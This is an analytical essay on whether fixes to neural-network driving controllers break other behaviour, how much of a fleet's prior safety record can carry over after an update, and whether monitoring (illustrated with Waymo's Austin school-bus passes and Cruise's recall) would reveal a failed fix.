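Two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values were both 78.3% accurate, but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would break about 5.2% of cases without improving overall accuracy. Replacing a much weaker network with a far better one still broke about 3%.

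Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, taught a classifier new categories and measured the effect on the old ones. With no countermeasure, 9.15% of the old-category images flipped from right to wrong. With their best method, 6.02% still flipped, while the error rate on those categories barely moved, from 25.55% to 25.46%. Someone who checked only the error rate would have missed these flips.

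Driving systems show the same pattern. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveAnchor*, describe a planner from the Chinese company Meituan. They fine-tuned it to avoid stationary obstacles and road edges, which is fairly close to a targeted fix, and then ran the old and new versions through 21,082 simulated cases in closed loop:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Passed before | 9,441 |
| Failed before, passed after | 969 |
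| Passed before, failed after | 754 |
| Passed after | 9,656 |

The net gain of 215 is progress on a hard set of cases. But the update broke about seven cases for every nine it fixed, and 8% of the cases the old version had passed now failed. Some of those changes may be noise, since re-running an unchanged driving system can also change the outcome.

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied noise and updates together. They updated two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded driving scenes, one group after another. These were routine updates, not repairs after an incident. The original PlanTF passed 32 of 56 test scenarios. After all seven updates, an average run failed about 12 of those 32 and passed about 5 of the 24 the original had failed.

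A single update changed the result, for better or worse, on 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside that update's training group. The overall pass rate fell by at most 6 points. When the researchers repeated the whole sequence with a different random seed, the two final planners disagreed on between 4 and 13 of the 56 scenarios. Much of the change therefore came from retraining itself, regardless of the new data. This gives a maker little reassurance, because the next release will contain those changes too.

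The training recipe may also have been poor, since training on all seven groups at once didn't beat the original planners either. A company with better methods might break fewer cases, so the study is stronger evidence about how to check an update than about how often updates fail.

Engineers can easily compare a planner's proposed path with a human driver's recorded path. Li and colleagues tried two release checks of this kind on 12 updated versions of PlanTF, and each check approved six. Every version that either check approved scored below the original in closed loop, although the drop was clear enough to rule out chance in the choice of scenarios for only three of them. The comparison could also make an improved planner look worse. One update moved the planned paths further from the human ones on 48 scenarios, yet the planner passed 13 more of those scenarios in simulation and failed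 none that it had passed before.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that could predict, across different language model updates, which cases would break. If driving networks are similar, engineers can't identify the fragile cases in advance and test only those.

### Protecting old behaviour during training

Engineers can reduce unwanted changes to other behaviour. Yan, Xiong and colleagues added a penalty whenever the new classifier's output departed from the old one's, with extra weight on images the old one had got right. This cut negative flips, where the new classifier gets wrong an image the old one got right, from 6.44% to 2.35%, and raised the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Averaging many networks cut the flips further, to 1.7%, but took roughly 16 times as many parameters.

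Li and colleagues tested two other methods. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier groups into each new round of training. Gradient projection removes the part of each training step that would alter the network's response to earlier inputs. In the braking example, using projection to protect the response to steam would leave only the second weight free to change.

The original Diffusion Planner passed 48 of the 56 scenarios. In the main run, it failed one of those 48 after training with replay, one after training with projection, and 28 after training without protection. But on a larger panel of 630 scenarios, both protected versions scored below the original, at 0.820 and 0.829 against 0.851. The small panel could not detect a loss of that size. In one projection run that the researchers traced, about 10% of the update still fell in the directions that projection was supposed to protect.

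The unprotected version that lost 28 scenarios had changed only a set of added weights equal to 0.61% of the network. The version with all its weights trained lost 14. A fix that changes few parameters can still change behaviour a lot, although makers sometimes describe such a fix as small.

Another precaution is to train on scenes that should *not* trigger the new behaviour. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, wanted driving models to react better to pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. For every such scene, they built a matching one with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. After five rounds of training, the share of scenes without a collision rose from 39% to 76.5% for one model and from 26% to 58% for another. Each model braked needlessly in at most 1.3% of the matching scenes.

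When the researchers left the twins out of training, the model learned to brake indiscriminately, which raised the collision-free rate to 94.4%. A maker that tested only scenes with pedestrians would have picked that version as the best.

One fix can also make the next less effective. Luo and colleagues trained the same models to stop before the line at stop signs. The original models reached success rates of 90% and 67% after this training, but those that had already had the pedestrian training reached only 60% and 36%.

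After an incident, the maker usually has few relevant recordings, which increases the risk that retraining will alter other behaviour. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) states that current methods overfit heavily to small sets of new data. It therefore tests robots on tasks other than the one they were retrained for, and vehicle makers could do the same.

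### Repairs that come with a proof

None of these training methods guarantees how a controller will behave on untested inputs. Researchers have tried to provide such a guarantee by treating repair as a mathematical problem.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* presents a method that guarantees the right output on every input in a list, using the smallest possible change to the weights of one layer. This is hard because a weight affects both the output and the points at which units switch on. The method makes two copies of the network. One copy determines which units are on and stays fixed, while the other computes the output. The output then depends linearly on the changed weights, so standard software can find the smallest change.

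The motivating example is an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, so the approach isn't limited to toy networks. It can also handle some infinite sets, such as every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy one. But "smallest" describes the change to the weights, not its effect on behaviour. The correction in the braking example was also the smallest, yet it disturbed the steam. Engineers could add the steam to the list, but the proof would still cover only what is on the list.

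Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, limit changes in behaviour directly. Networks built from units like max(0, *z*) divide their inputs into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. Fu and Li add a small patch network that is active in the faulty region and fades to zero just outside it. The output stays exactly the same in regions that don't border the repaired one. In bordering regions it may change, but not enough to make a correct region incorrect.

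In one worked example, the output must stay between 0 and 2, but in one region it reaches 3. The patch subtracts half of each input, which lowers the maximum to 2 and does not change distant regions.

A maker would want this guarantee for the no-regression claim, at least for the network on its own. But the regions can be very small. A large vision network divides its inputs into an enormous number of them, and describing one can take an inequality for every unit in the network. Images of the man with the trolley in consecutive video frames may well fall in different regions. A patch for a single region would then resemble the narrow guard, giving strong support to the no-regression claim but hardly any to the class claim. Fu and Li's method can repair several regions at once, but someone has to specify them, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a person.

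Differential verification checks a repair made by another method. It tries to prove that the outputs of the old and new networks differ by no more than a set amount for every input in a stated range. ReluDiff, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang published in 2020, does this by tracking the difference between the networks layer by layer.

The braking network shows why that helps. If each unit's output can range from 0 to 2, the old braking lies between 0 and 5 and the new braking between 0 and 8. Judging from those ranges alone, the two could differ by as much as 8. But the difference is 1 × unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2, which can't exceed 3.

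Paulsen and his co-authors compared networks, including aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units, with copies whose weights they had rounded slightly. Retraining after an incident usually changes the weights much more, which loosens the provable limit on how far the outputs can differ. The fix is also meant to change behaviour in the target class, so engineers have to exclude that class from the range of inputs the limit covers, which again raises the problem of describing it.

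Incremental verification reuses an old safety proof. A verifier often splits a hard problem into many cases, and it can try the same split on the changed network instead of starting again. This saves time when the two networks are similar, but it only helps a maker that already had a proof. Fu and Li note that repair methods based on verification don't scale beyond a few hundred units. A controller for an insulin pump could be that small, but a driverless car's vision system is far bigger.

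### Guards around an unchanged network

A runtime guard checks each action before the vehicle carries it out, and blocks or replaces any action that breaks a rule. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) names two driving systems, SafetyNet and InterFuser, that use handwritten rules to check or constrain a learned planner. In DriveAnchor's production version, a selector rejects any proposed path that fails checks on physical limits, obstacles or time to collision. If no path passes, a rule-based planner takes over.

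The locality argument is simplest for a new guard, because the old command goes through unchanged whenever the guard's condition is false, whatever the size of the network. The guard still needs sensors that can detect the danger, and it can trigger when it shouldn't.

This argument is weaker for retraining, because an existing guard may miss some of what the new network gets wrong. A guard can only block actions that break its rules, and a retrained planner can fail in many other ways. DriveAnchor's 754 newly failing cases are evidence of this, because the tests scored the path the vehicle followed after the selector had acted.

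*FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) freezes a robot's network and adds eight small learned corrections, plus a learned gate that either picks one of them or leaves the original output unchanged. On four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 49.5% to 60.5%, compared with 52.75% for ordinary retraining. One retraining method that also used recorded failures cut success on a bread-placing task from 52% to 29%. When the gate picks no correction, the network's output is exactly what it was before. But the gate is itself a trained network, so engineers have to test when it applies a correction and can't read that from a rule.

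### When locality can replace full retesting

A maker can reasonably skip most retesting if it can list the situations in which the new system acts differently. If the change is a handwritten guard added to an unchanged network, the maker can compile that list from its own recordings. Suppose the guard would have triggered in 40 of 100,000 recorded encounters, 31 of them with people in the road and 9 with something else. In the other 99,960, the old and new shuttles would have done the same thing. The engineers can concentrate on the 40, especially the 9, and simulate each one from when the guard triggers until the shuttle is driving normally again, because the new stop may lead to situations that the old shuttle never reached.

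They also need a change impact analysis to find every function that uses the changed signal, because a fault can appear in one of those functions instead, as it did after Waymo's August 2025 release.

A patch like Fu and Li's could support the same argument if the engineers counted how many recorded inputs fall in or next to the repaired region. For a small controller with known physics, a new proof covering the whole closed loop would be better.

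Retraining provides no such list. Engineers should run both networks on old recordings and look for large differences, but the result covers only the recorded inputs. The maker has to test the retrained network in full, in closed loop, and compare it case by case with the version in service. It also needs to know how many cases switch between pass and fail when only the random seed changes. Then somebody has to look at the cases that got worse, because a net gain of 215 passes would not justify the change if the 754 new failures included running over pedestrians.

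## How much of the old safety record still counts after a fix?

Waymo's fleet had driven many millions of miles by August 2025, but that record was a poor predictor of how the cars would behave around school buses after that month's software release.

Makers still tend to cite every mile or hour their systems have logged, regardless of version. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that any software update, equipment change or expansion into a new area can make past crash data less predictive. But most of a car stays the same after a fix, so discarding its whole record would be wasteful.

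### What a clean record can support

Suppose a fleet's failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is

e^(−*rn*)

If a fleet fails at a rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is e^(−*rn*), which is 5% when *rn* is 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a failure, its maker can rule out any rate above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. With one failure in the record, the calculation uses the chance of at most one failure, e^(−*rn*) × (1 + *rn*), which is 5% when *rn* is 4.74.

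| Failures in *n* miles | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* |
| 10 | 16.96/*n* |

If a fleet has one collision in 10 million miles, the upper bound on its collision rate is one per 2.1 million miles. If the maker fixes the cause and deletes the collision from the record, the bound falls by 37%, to one per 3.3 million miles. The fleet has driven no more miles, so the whole reduction comes from assuming that the fix is perfect.

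Even a perfect fix may not justify deleting a crash from the safety record, because a single crash is weak evidence of how much of the failure rate its cause accounted for. In Koopman's heavy-tailed example, each cause accounted for only 0.001% of that rate. Deleting failures would also let a maker that had ten crashes and fixed each cause claim the same bound on the failure rate as a maker that had none.

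The maker can keep the 4.74 figure under a weaker assumption, that the fixed system fails no more often than the old one. Any upper bound on the old failure rate then also holds for the new one, so the maker can carry over the whole record, including the crash.

"No worse" in this sense is weaker than the no-regression claim. A fix that prevents ten late stops and causes three new ones has made something else worse, but the system fails less often than before.

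### Rates too low to measure

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers in the United States. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet would take a little over two and a half years at its autumn 2025 rate of two million miles a week, but no single version of its software would stay in use that long.

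Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is far lower still, at less than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 test rigs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) sets out how little testing and other available methods can establish about such rates before a system enters service. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year. They also argued that running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently at rates that low.

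*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### How much to test after a failure

A cautious regulator might ignore the old record and make the repaired system pass the original test again. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines that policy for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. Reaching that target takes 4,602 such occasions in a row without a failure.

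If the software fails partway through, repeating the same test is less strict than it seems, because it discards the failure along with the earlier successes. Software with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each time, so a maker that kept retrying with useless fixes would eventually pass.

Littlewood and Wright instead count both the successes and the failure, which raises the total to 6,635 demands. They also consider a target of a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. This also takes 4,602 failure-free demands at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229.

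| Demand on which the software failed | Further clean demands, failure-rate target | Further clean demands, prediction target |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 | 4,627 |

With the failure-rate target, the second test is shorter than the first if the failure came late. With the prediction target, the second test is always longer, which is partly why Littlewood and Wright prefer that target for safety-critical systems.

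Littlewood and Wright give the maker no credit for the fix in their calculations, because the fault it removed may have caused only a tiny part of the failure rate. They also assume that the fix does no harm, but admit that this isn't cautious enough, since a bad fix could make the software worse by any amount.

### The case against starting again

Driverless fleets change their software too often for each version to build up its own safety record. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version drives 12 million miles. If a version causes no deaths in that time, the upper bound on its death rate is 25 per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate. Restarting the count with each update would leave every version unproven, and a maker that repaired a known fault would lose its safety record.

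In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) write that repeating substantial road testing for each version "seems unaffordable". In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) similarly complain that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They point out that small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do.

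That point is fair for ordinary code, but it is less reassuring for learned controllers such as the planner PlanTF, because a single update changed so many test results.

Makers who carry over the old safety record can become overconfident in the fixed system. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, observes that some standards invite this by allowing evidence from before a change without saying how much weight it deserves.

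### Adding doubt about the fix

A simple rule gives a first answer:

P(new meets target) ≥ P(old meets target) + P(new is no worse than old) − 1

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old shuttle met its safety target, and 90% sure that the fixed one is no worse. The fixed shuttle can miss the target only if the old one missed it (5%) or the fix made it worse (10%). The chance that at least one of these happened is at most 15%, which is the total if they never happen together. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that the fixed shuttle meets the target.

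More miles with the old software can raise only the assessor's 95% confidence in the old shuttle. Even if that reached 100%, overall confidence would rise only to 90%, the assessor's confidence in the fix.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) builds this reasoning into a fuller model that includes test results for the new system. It treats the failure probabilities of the old and new systems as two unknown numbers. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor would have to say in advance how likely every pair of values is, then update those beliefs as results came in. Hardly anyone could justify such detailed prior beliefs.

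Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks only for statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000". It then considers every set of starting beliefs consistent with those statements and reports the worst result. With that statement about the old system, the worst-case average probability that the new system will fail on its next demand is:

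| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.00135 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The simple rule gives 0.111 because the assessor can be at least 89% sure that the new system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and in the worst case the other 11% is the chance that it fails every time. Ten clean tests are enough to make that worst case very unlikely.

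But no number of failure-free tests brings the result below 0.001. The assessor said that the old system fails *at most* once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is *no worse*. Both statements would be true if each system failed exactly once in 1,000 demands, so the method never rules out that rate.

The worst case can be lower if the assessor has some confidence that the old system had no faults. With 50% confidence in that and 90% confidence that the new system is no worse, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to 0.000037. An engineer might be able to defend such a belief about a short piece of ordinary code, but could hardly defend it about a vision network. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite repeated studies in which even the best pedestrian detectors made errors.

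An assessor who can say how likely each possible failure rate was for the old system also faces a lower limit on the failure rate they can claim for the new one. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the limit is about one failure in 10,000 demands with 90% confidence in the change, and one in 100,000 with 99%. Stronger evidence about the fix can therefore help more than a longer record.

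They stress that their numbers are invented, and they know of no real case in which anyone has quantified the belief that a new system was no worse than the old one.

### An improvement can make a passed test less convincing

Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one can still be too optimistic if they start with the same beliefs about it as about the old one and then add the new test results. This is surprising because the approach might seem cautious.

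Suppose the old shuttle was equally likely to have a failure rate of one in 10,000 encounters or one in 100. The fixed shuttle then completes 300 encounters without a failure. If the same two rates were possible for the fixed shuttle, it would have only a 5% chance of this result at the worse rate, so the result would nearly rule that rate out. The average failure probability would then be about one in 1,700.

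Now suppose the fix leaves a good shuttle unchanged but improves a bad one from one failure in 100 to one in 300. The bad shuttle now has a 37% chance of completing the 300 encounters without a failure, so the same result is much weaker evidence that the shuttle is a good one. The average failure probability is about one in 1,000.

The difference grows with more testing. In one of the paper's examples, the worst case after 100,000 demands without a failure is about 26 failures per million, whereas starting with the old system's distribution would give about nine per million.

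### Applying the method to driverless cars

The 2022 paper by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues extends this work to changed vehicles and addresses an odd result in earlier models. In one example, a longer clean record for the old version raised confidence in the new one up to about 500 million demands, then began to lower it.

The cause was how the assessor had stated the belief in improvement. If cars built by a new method are *usually* better than cars built by an old one, learning that one old car is exceptionally good makes it more likely that its replacement is worse.

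A targeted fix may justify a stronger belief. Whatever the old version's true failure rate, the assessor may be, say, 90% sure that the fix didn't raise it. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. With a very long clean record for the old version, the worst-case odds that the new version meets its target are

odds = *φ*/(1 − *φ*) × [(1 − *ε*)/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ

where *φ* is the confidence that the change did no harm, *p* is the highest acceptable failure probability, *ε* is a lower probability that the developers were aiming for, and *n* is the number of clean trips since the change.

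Suppose the target is at most one failure per million trips, the developers aimed for one per 10 million, and *φ* is 90%, so the odds begin at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or 19 to 1, takes about 830,000 clean trips. An assessor who had no old record to use and began at 50% would need about 3.3 million. The old record and the argument for the fix together replace about three-quarters of the new driving.

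Old evidence helps most just after the change, when there is little experience with the new version, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) also find in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*. But a regulator that required only 90% confidence could, in theory, approve the new version in this example before its first trip. The decision would then depend heavily on someone's estimate of *φ*.

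That estimate needs support. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues consider changes where comparing the two designs shows that the new one is safer, unless the analysis is wrong. Adding an independent guard can meet that condition, but retraining a network usually can't. They also warn that a change meant to improve performance may not improve safety.

Their formula also assumes that the old record has no failures, whereas a targeted fix follows a failure. Salako and Muhammad calculate how much more evidence is needed after one failure if the software stays the same. They consider a monitor that decides whether to interrupt the car's planned action and can err by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. In one case, it makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first error. If the log records only that an error occurred, restoring 95% confidence seems to take about 10 billion more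 correct decisions. If the log also records the type of error, the worst case is about 10 *trillion*.

An assessor may be unable to rule out that a good monitor would never miss a danger. In the worst case, a single miss then means the monitor isn't good, and no amount of failure-free driving can restore confidence in it.

These figures come from an extreme reliability target and deliberately pessimistic reasoning, so they are little guide to how long a real fleet should drive. But they show that a maker shouldn't reduce its log to a count of failures. Salako and Muhammad also limit their results to the time between significant software updates, unless the assessor extends the model to cover the change.

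### What would justify a middle course

A maker that wants credit for its old safety record could start with the history of its own updates. Salako and colleagues say that confidence in a fix should reflect how often fixes to similar systems, approved in similar ways, have reduced reliability. If 2 of a maker's last 50 updates made its cars fail more often, the 95% upper bound on its share of harmful updates is about 12%. The maker could then be about 88% confident that its next update won't be harmful, provided that update is similar to the earlier ones and the maker would have noticed if more of them had done harm.

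A maker without such a history has less evidence to use. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% may be cautious for bug fixes, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. If confidence in the old system is 95%, the simple rule would then give only 45% confidence in the new one.

The maker can also divide the record by situation. *CUBICS* (2026) keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation instead of one figure for the whole system. This approach works well when a fix can affect only some kinds of situation. Suppose a shuttle fleet had one failure in 10 million encounters, and the maker adds a handwritten guard that would trigger in 0.04% of encounters. In all other encounters the shuttle behaves as before, so the old bound of 4.74 failures per 10 million encounters still covers them.

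For the encounters where the guard triggers, the maker starts again and runs 3,000 of them in a trustworthy simulator without a failure. The upper bound there is one failure in 1,000, which adds 0.4 failures per million encounters overall:

total bound = 0.47 + 0.40 = 0.87 failures per million encounters

Each part has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the maker can be at least 90% confident in the total. Without the old record, it would need about 2.6 million new encounters to reach the same bound with the same confidence. If the maker retrains the network, it can't use the old record to reduce the number of new encounters in this way.

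The maker can also limit how much the fixed system drives until it has a record of its own. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) links each stage of a rollout to a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead. Safe operation during that period then supports a prediction about a longer one.

A formula from Littlewood and Wright gives a rough idea of the pace. For an assessor with no other information,

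chance of *m* more miles without a failure = *n*/(*n* + *m*)

after *n* clean miles. A fleet with a clean record therefore has only an even chance of doubling it without a failure. If the regulator wants a 90% chance of getting through each stage, 900,000 clean miles justify 100,000 more, and a million then justify about 111,000. At that pace, the fleet needs 22 stages to increase its record tenfold.

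Good evidence from before the release allows larger steps. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes the same point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Every maker takes precautions before putting a car on the road, and how confident we can be after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence those precautions already justified.

A 10% chance of failure at every stage is tolerable only if the failure is minor, such as a late stop with nobody nearby. If one such failure occurs, the formula squares the fraction, so 900,000 miles justify only about 49,000 more.

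## Would monitoring reveal a failed fix in time?

A staged rollout protects people only if somebody notices that the fix isn't working and stops the next stage. The change plans behind the third view have the same weakness. The number of warnings to expect is

expected reports = failures per mile × miles driven × chance that someone notices each failure

Suppose a fix does nothing, and the old failure rate would lead to *m* reports on average over some period. As with failure-free miles, the chance of getting no reports is e^(−*m*). Getting no reports is therefore good evidence that the fix did something if *m* is 3, but almost no evidence if *m* is 0.1, because a useless fix would then lead to no reports 90% of the time.

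### Counting passes in Austin

Few dangerous failures are easier to monitor than Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin. It happened more than once a week, and School Transportation News reports that the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses.

Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the first 19 illegal passes happened between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. That is about 1.5 passes a week over a little more than 12 school weeks. Waymo finished installing its hotfix on 17 November. The next pass came on 1 December, when the bus had been showing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists further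 passes on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

Thanksgiving and the winter holidays reduce the period from 18 November to mid-January to roughly six school weeks. At the old rate, the district would have expected about nine passes in that time, but it counted five. If passes occur independently at a constant average rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* of them when *m* are expected:

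e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

Adding this up for *k* from 0 to 5, with *m* = 9, gives a 12% chance of a count this low even if the hotfix did nothing. The old rate is an estimate from only 19 passes, and allowing for that raises the chance to about 14%.

The pass on 1 December was enough to show that the hotfix didn't end the problem. These counts can't show whether it helped at all, though five passes is roughly what a fix that halved the rate would produce.

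The result also changes a good deal with reasonable changes in the assumptions:

| Assumption | Passes expected at the old rate | Passes counted | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six school weeks after the fix | 9 | 5 | 12% |
| Five school weeks instead of six | 7.5 | 5 | 24% |
| The "before" period ends on 4 November | 7.6 | 5 | 23% |
| One more pass, on 14 January | 9 | 6 | 21% |
| A quarter more Waymo driving after the fix | 11.3 | 5 | 3% |

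The third row leaves out the five passes the district counted during the rollout, when some cars already had the hotfix. The fourth adds a pass the NTSB is investigating. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) mentions another pass on 19 January, but that was Martin Luther King Day, when schools normally close, so the date may be an error for 19 December.

The last row matters most because five passes would be fairly good evidence of improvement if Waymo's cars met many more buses after the fix than before it. Waymo's national fleet grew from 3,067 cars to 4,488 over the following year. By that standard, growth of a quarter within two months would be fast, but Austin may not have followed the national trend. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars met in Austin each week.

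The faulty release complicates the comparison further. Most cars didn't have it until mid-September, so the first month of the school year provides little evidence about the fault the hotfix was meant to remove. Waymo's own list is a better guide to that fault. It contains 12 citations in about nine school weeks and none between 17 November and the filing of 10 December. If the earlier rate had continued, about three would have been expected in that gap, and the chance of none would have been about 4%. This somewhat supports the narrow claim that the hotfix removed the fault, although Waymo chose which citations to list, and some from early December may not have reached the list yet.

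A perfect fix would have shown up quickly, because at the old rate there was only a 5% chance of two school weeks without a pass. A fix that halved the rate is much harder to recognise. The district would need to count passes for about 14 school weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, and Waymo's cars would pass about ten more buses in that time.

More time should settle whether the problem has shrunk. Federal investigators are looking into a pass on 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). At the old rate, the roughly 20 school weeks since then would have led to 30 passes in Austin alone. If Waymo's claim is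 true, and the cameras and police have kept working as before, chance could hardly explain the lack of citations.

But it would be hard to attribute any improvement to the November hotfix. The Verge reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing in early February that the company had already added further fixes. The longer a company monitors one fix, the more other changes it makes, so the effect of that fix becomes harder to isolate.

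### A failure too rare to count

By contrast, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise estimated that without the update to fix its collision-detection fault, a "similar collision with a risk of serious injury" would happen again every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to The Hill's *GM recalls nearly 1,000 driverless cars after San Francisco collision*.

By the 3/*n* rule, the updated cars would have to drive 30 million miles without a recurrence to show with 95% confidence that they did better than the first figure, or 300 million miles if the second figure was right. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025, would take 15 weeks to cover the shorter distance and almost three years to cover the longer one. Showing that the update had cut the rate to a tenth would take ten times as long.

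Monitoring would also be slow to expose a useless update, and the first sign of failure might be another person under a car. In the first million miles, the chance of a recurrence would be about 10% at the higher rate and 1% at the lower one. Cruise could have watched its cars carefully over that distance, seen no recurrence, and learned almost nothing about whether the update worked.

Cruise first tried the update in test cars with human safety drivers, according to Krisher. This was a sensible way to check whether the new software caused everyday problems. But it could reveal little about whether the update fixed the fault, because hardly any of those cars would be in the kind of collision that could trigger it, and a safety driver would normally take over after one.

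### What the monitoring tools can detect

In a **staged release**, the maker gives the new software to a few cars first. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, and 5% of its cars get an update that causes dangerous braking once every 50,000 miles on average. Those cars drive 100,000 miles in the first week, so there is an 86% chance that the problem appears that week, before the other 95% have the update. If the braking happens once every 10 million miles, the chance is 1%.

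Releasing a fix in stages also lets a company compare the old and new versions at the same time of year and in the same weather. Waymo's rollout could have tested its hotfix this way. If half of its Austin cars had the hotfix in early November and the hotfix had no effect, the chance that all five passes in that period came from cars without it would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Waymo knows which software each car was running, but its recall report doesn't list the version involved in each pass.

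**Shadow running** runs the new software on the car's computer alongside the old. Both versions receive the same sensor data, and the new one computes what it would do, but the old one keeps control. This resembles open-loop replay on live data, and it can cover millions of miles without the new version endangering anyone. For example, shadow running would have revealed that the retrained shuttle braked for steam long before the new software could brake in front of a bus.

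Shadow running would also have suited the school-bus fault. Each time the old software set off past flashing lights, engineers could have checked whether the new version would have stayed still. Like open-loop replay, it can't show what happens after the two versions disagree. A shadow version also can't ask a remote assistant a question and act on the answer, so it would have missed the error of 12 January. Somebody also has to judge the disagreements, and if the versions differ once every 100 miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week produces 20,000 weekly cases to sort.

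**Near-miss indicators** count milder events that tend to come before harm. Waymo's field monitoring detected such an event in September 2025, when it found the first known case of the school-bus fault. Cruise might have counted light contacts, such as a bumped bumper, in which the software misclassified the collision. If these errors were 100 times as common as the dangerous kind, Cruise would need 300,000 to 3 million miles to confirm that they had become rarer, instead of the 30 million to 300 million needed for the dangerous kind.

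The saving depends on the fix reducing near misses and serious failures together, which it may not do. A guard that brakes at the last moment could prevent collisions while causing more hard stops, so the indicator would get worse as the shuttle got safer. Engineers could also tune a fix until the indicator looks good without changing the rare case that injures people.

An **alarm threshold** says how many failures will trigger action, and the maker sets it before the release. For Austin, it could have been three passes in the first four school weeks after full deployment:

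| True effect of the fix | Passes expected in four weeks | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 6 | 94% |
| Halves the rate | 3 | 58% |
| Cuts the rate by 90% | 0.6 | 2% |

By this rule, the alarm would have gone off on 12 December, before the last two of the five passes. The example benefits from hindsight, but the calculation required only the old rate, which Waymo had from the district's letter of 20 November. The operator also needs a planned response to an alarm. Rolling back the fix would have restored the original fault, but Waymo could have kept its cars away from bus stops at loading times.

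Without a threshold, people can explain away each new failure. But a threshold applies only to failures that someone notices, and no threshold would have made Cruise's fault visible sooner.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA had already questioned one large software remedy in use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, which steers and manages speed while the driver is supposed to supervise, might not do enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's earlier investigation had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part.

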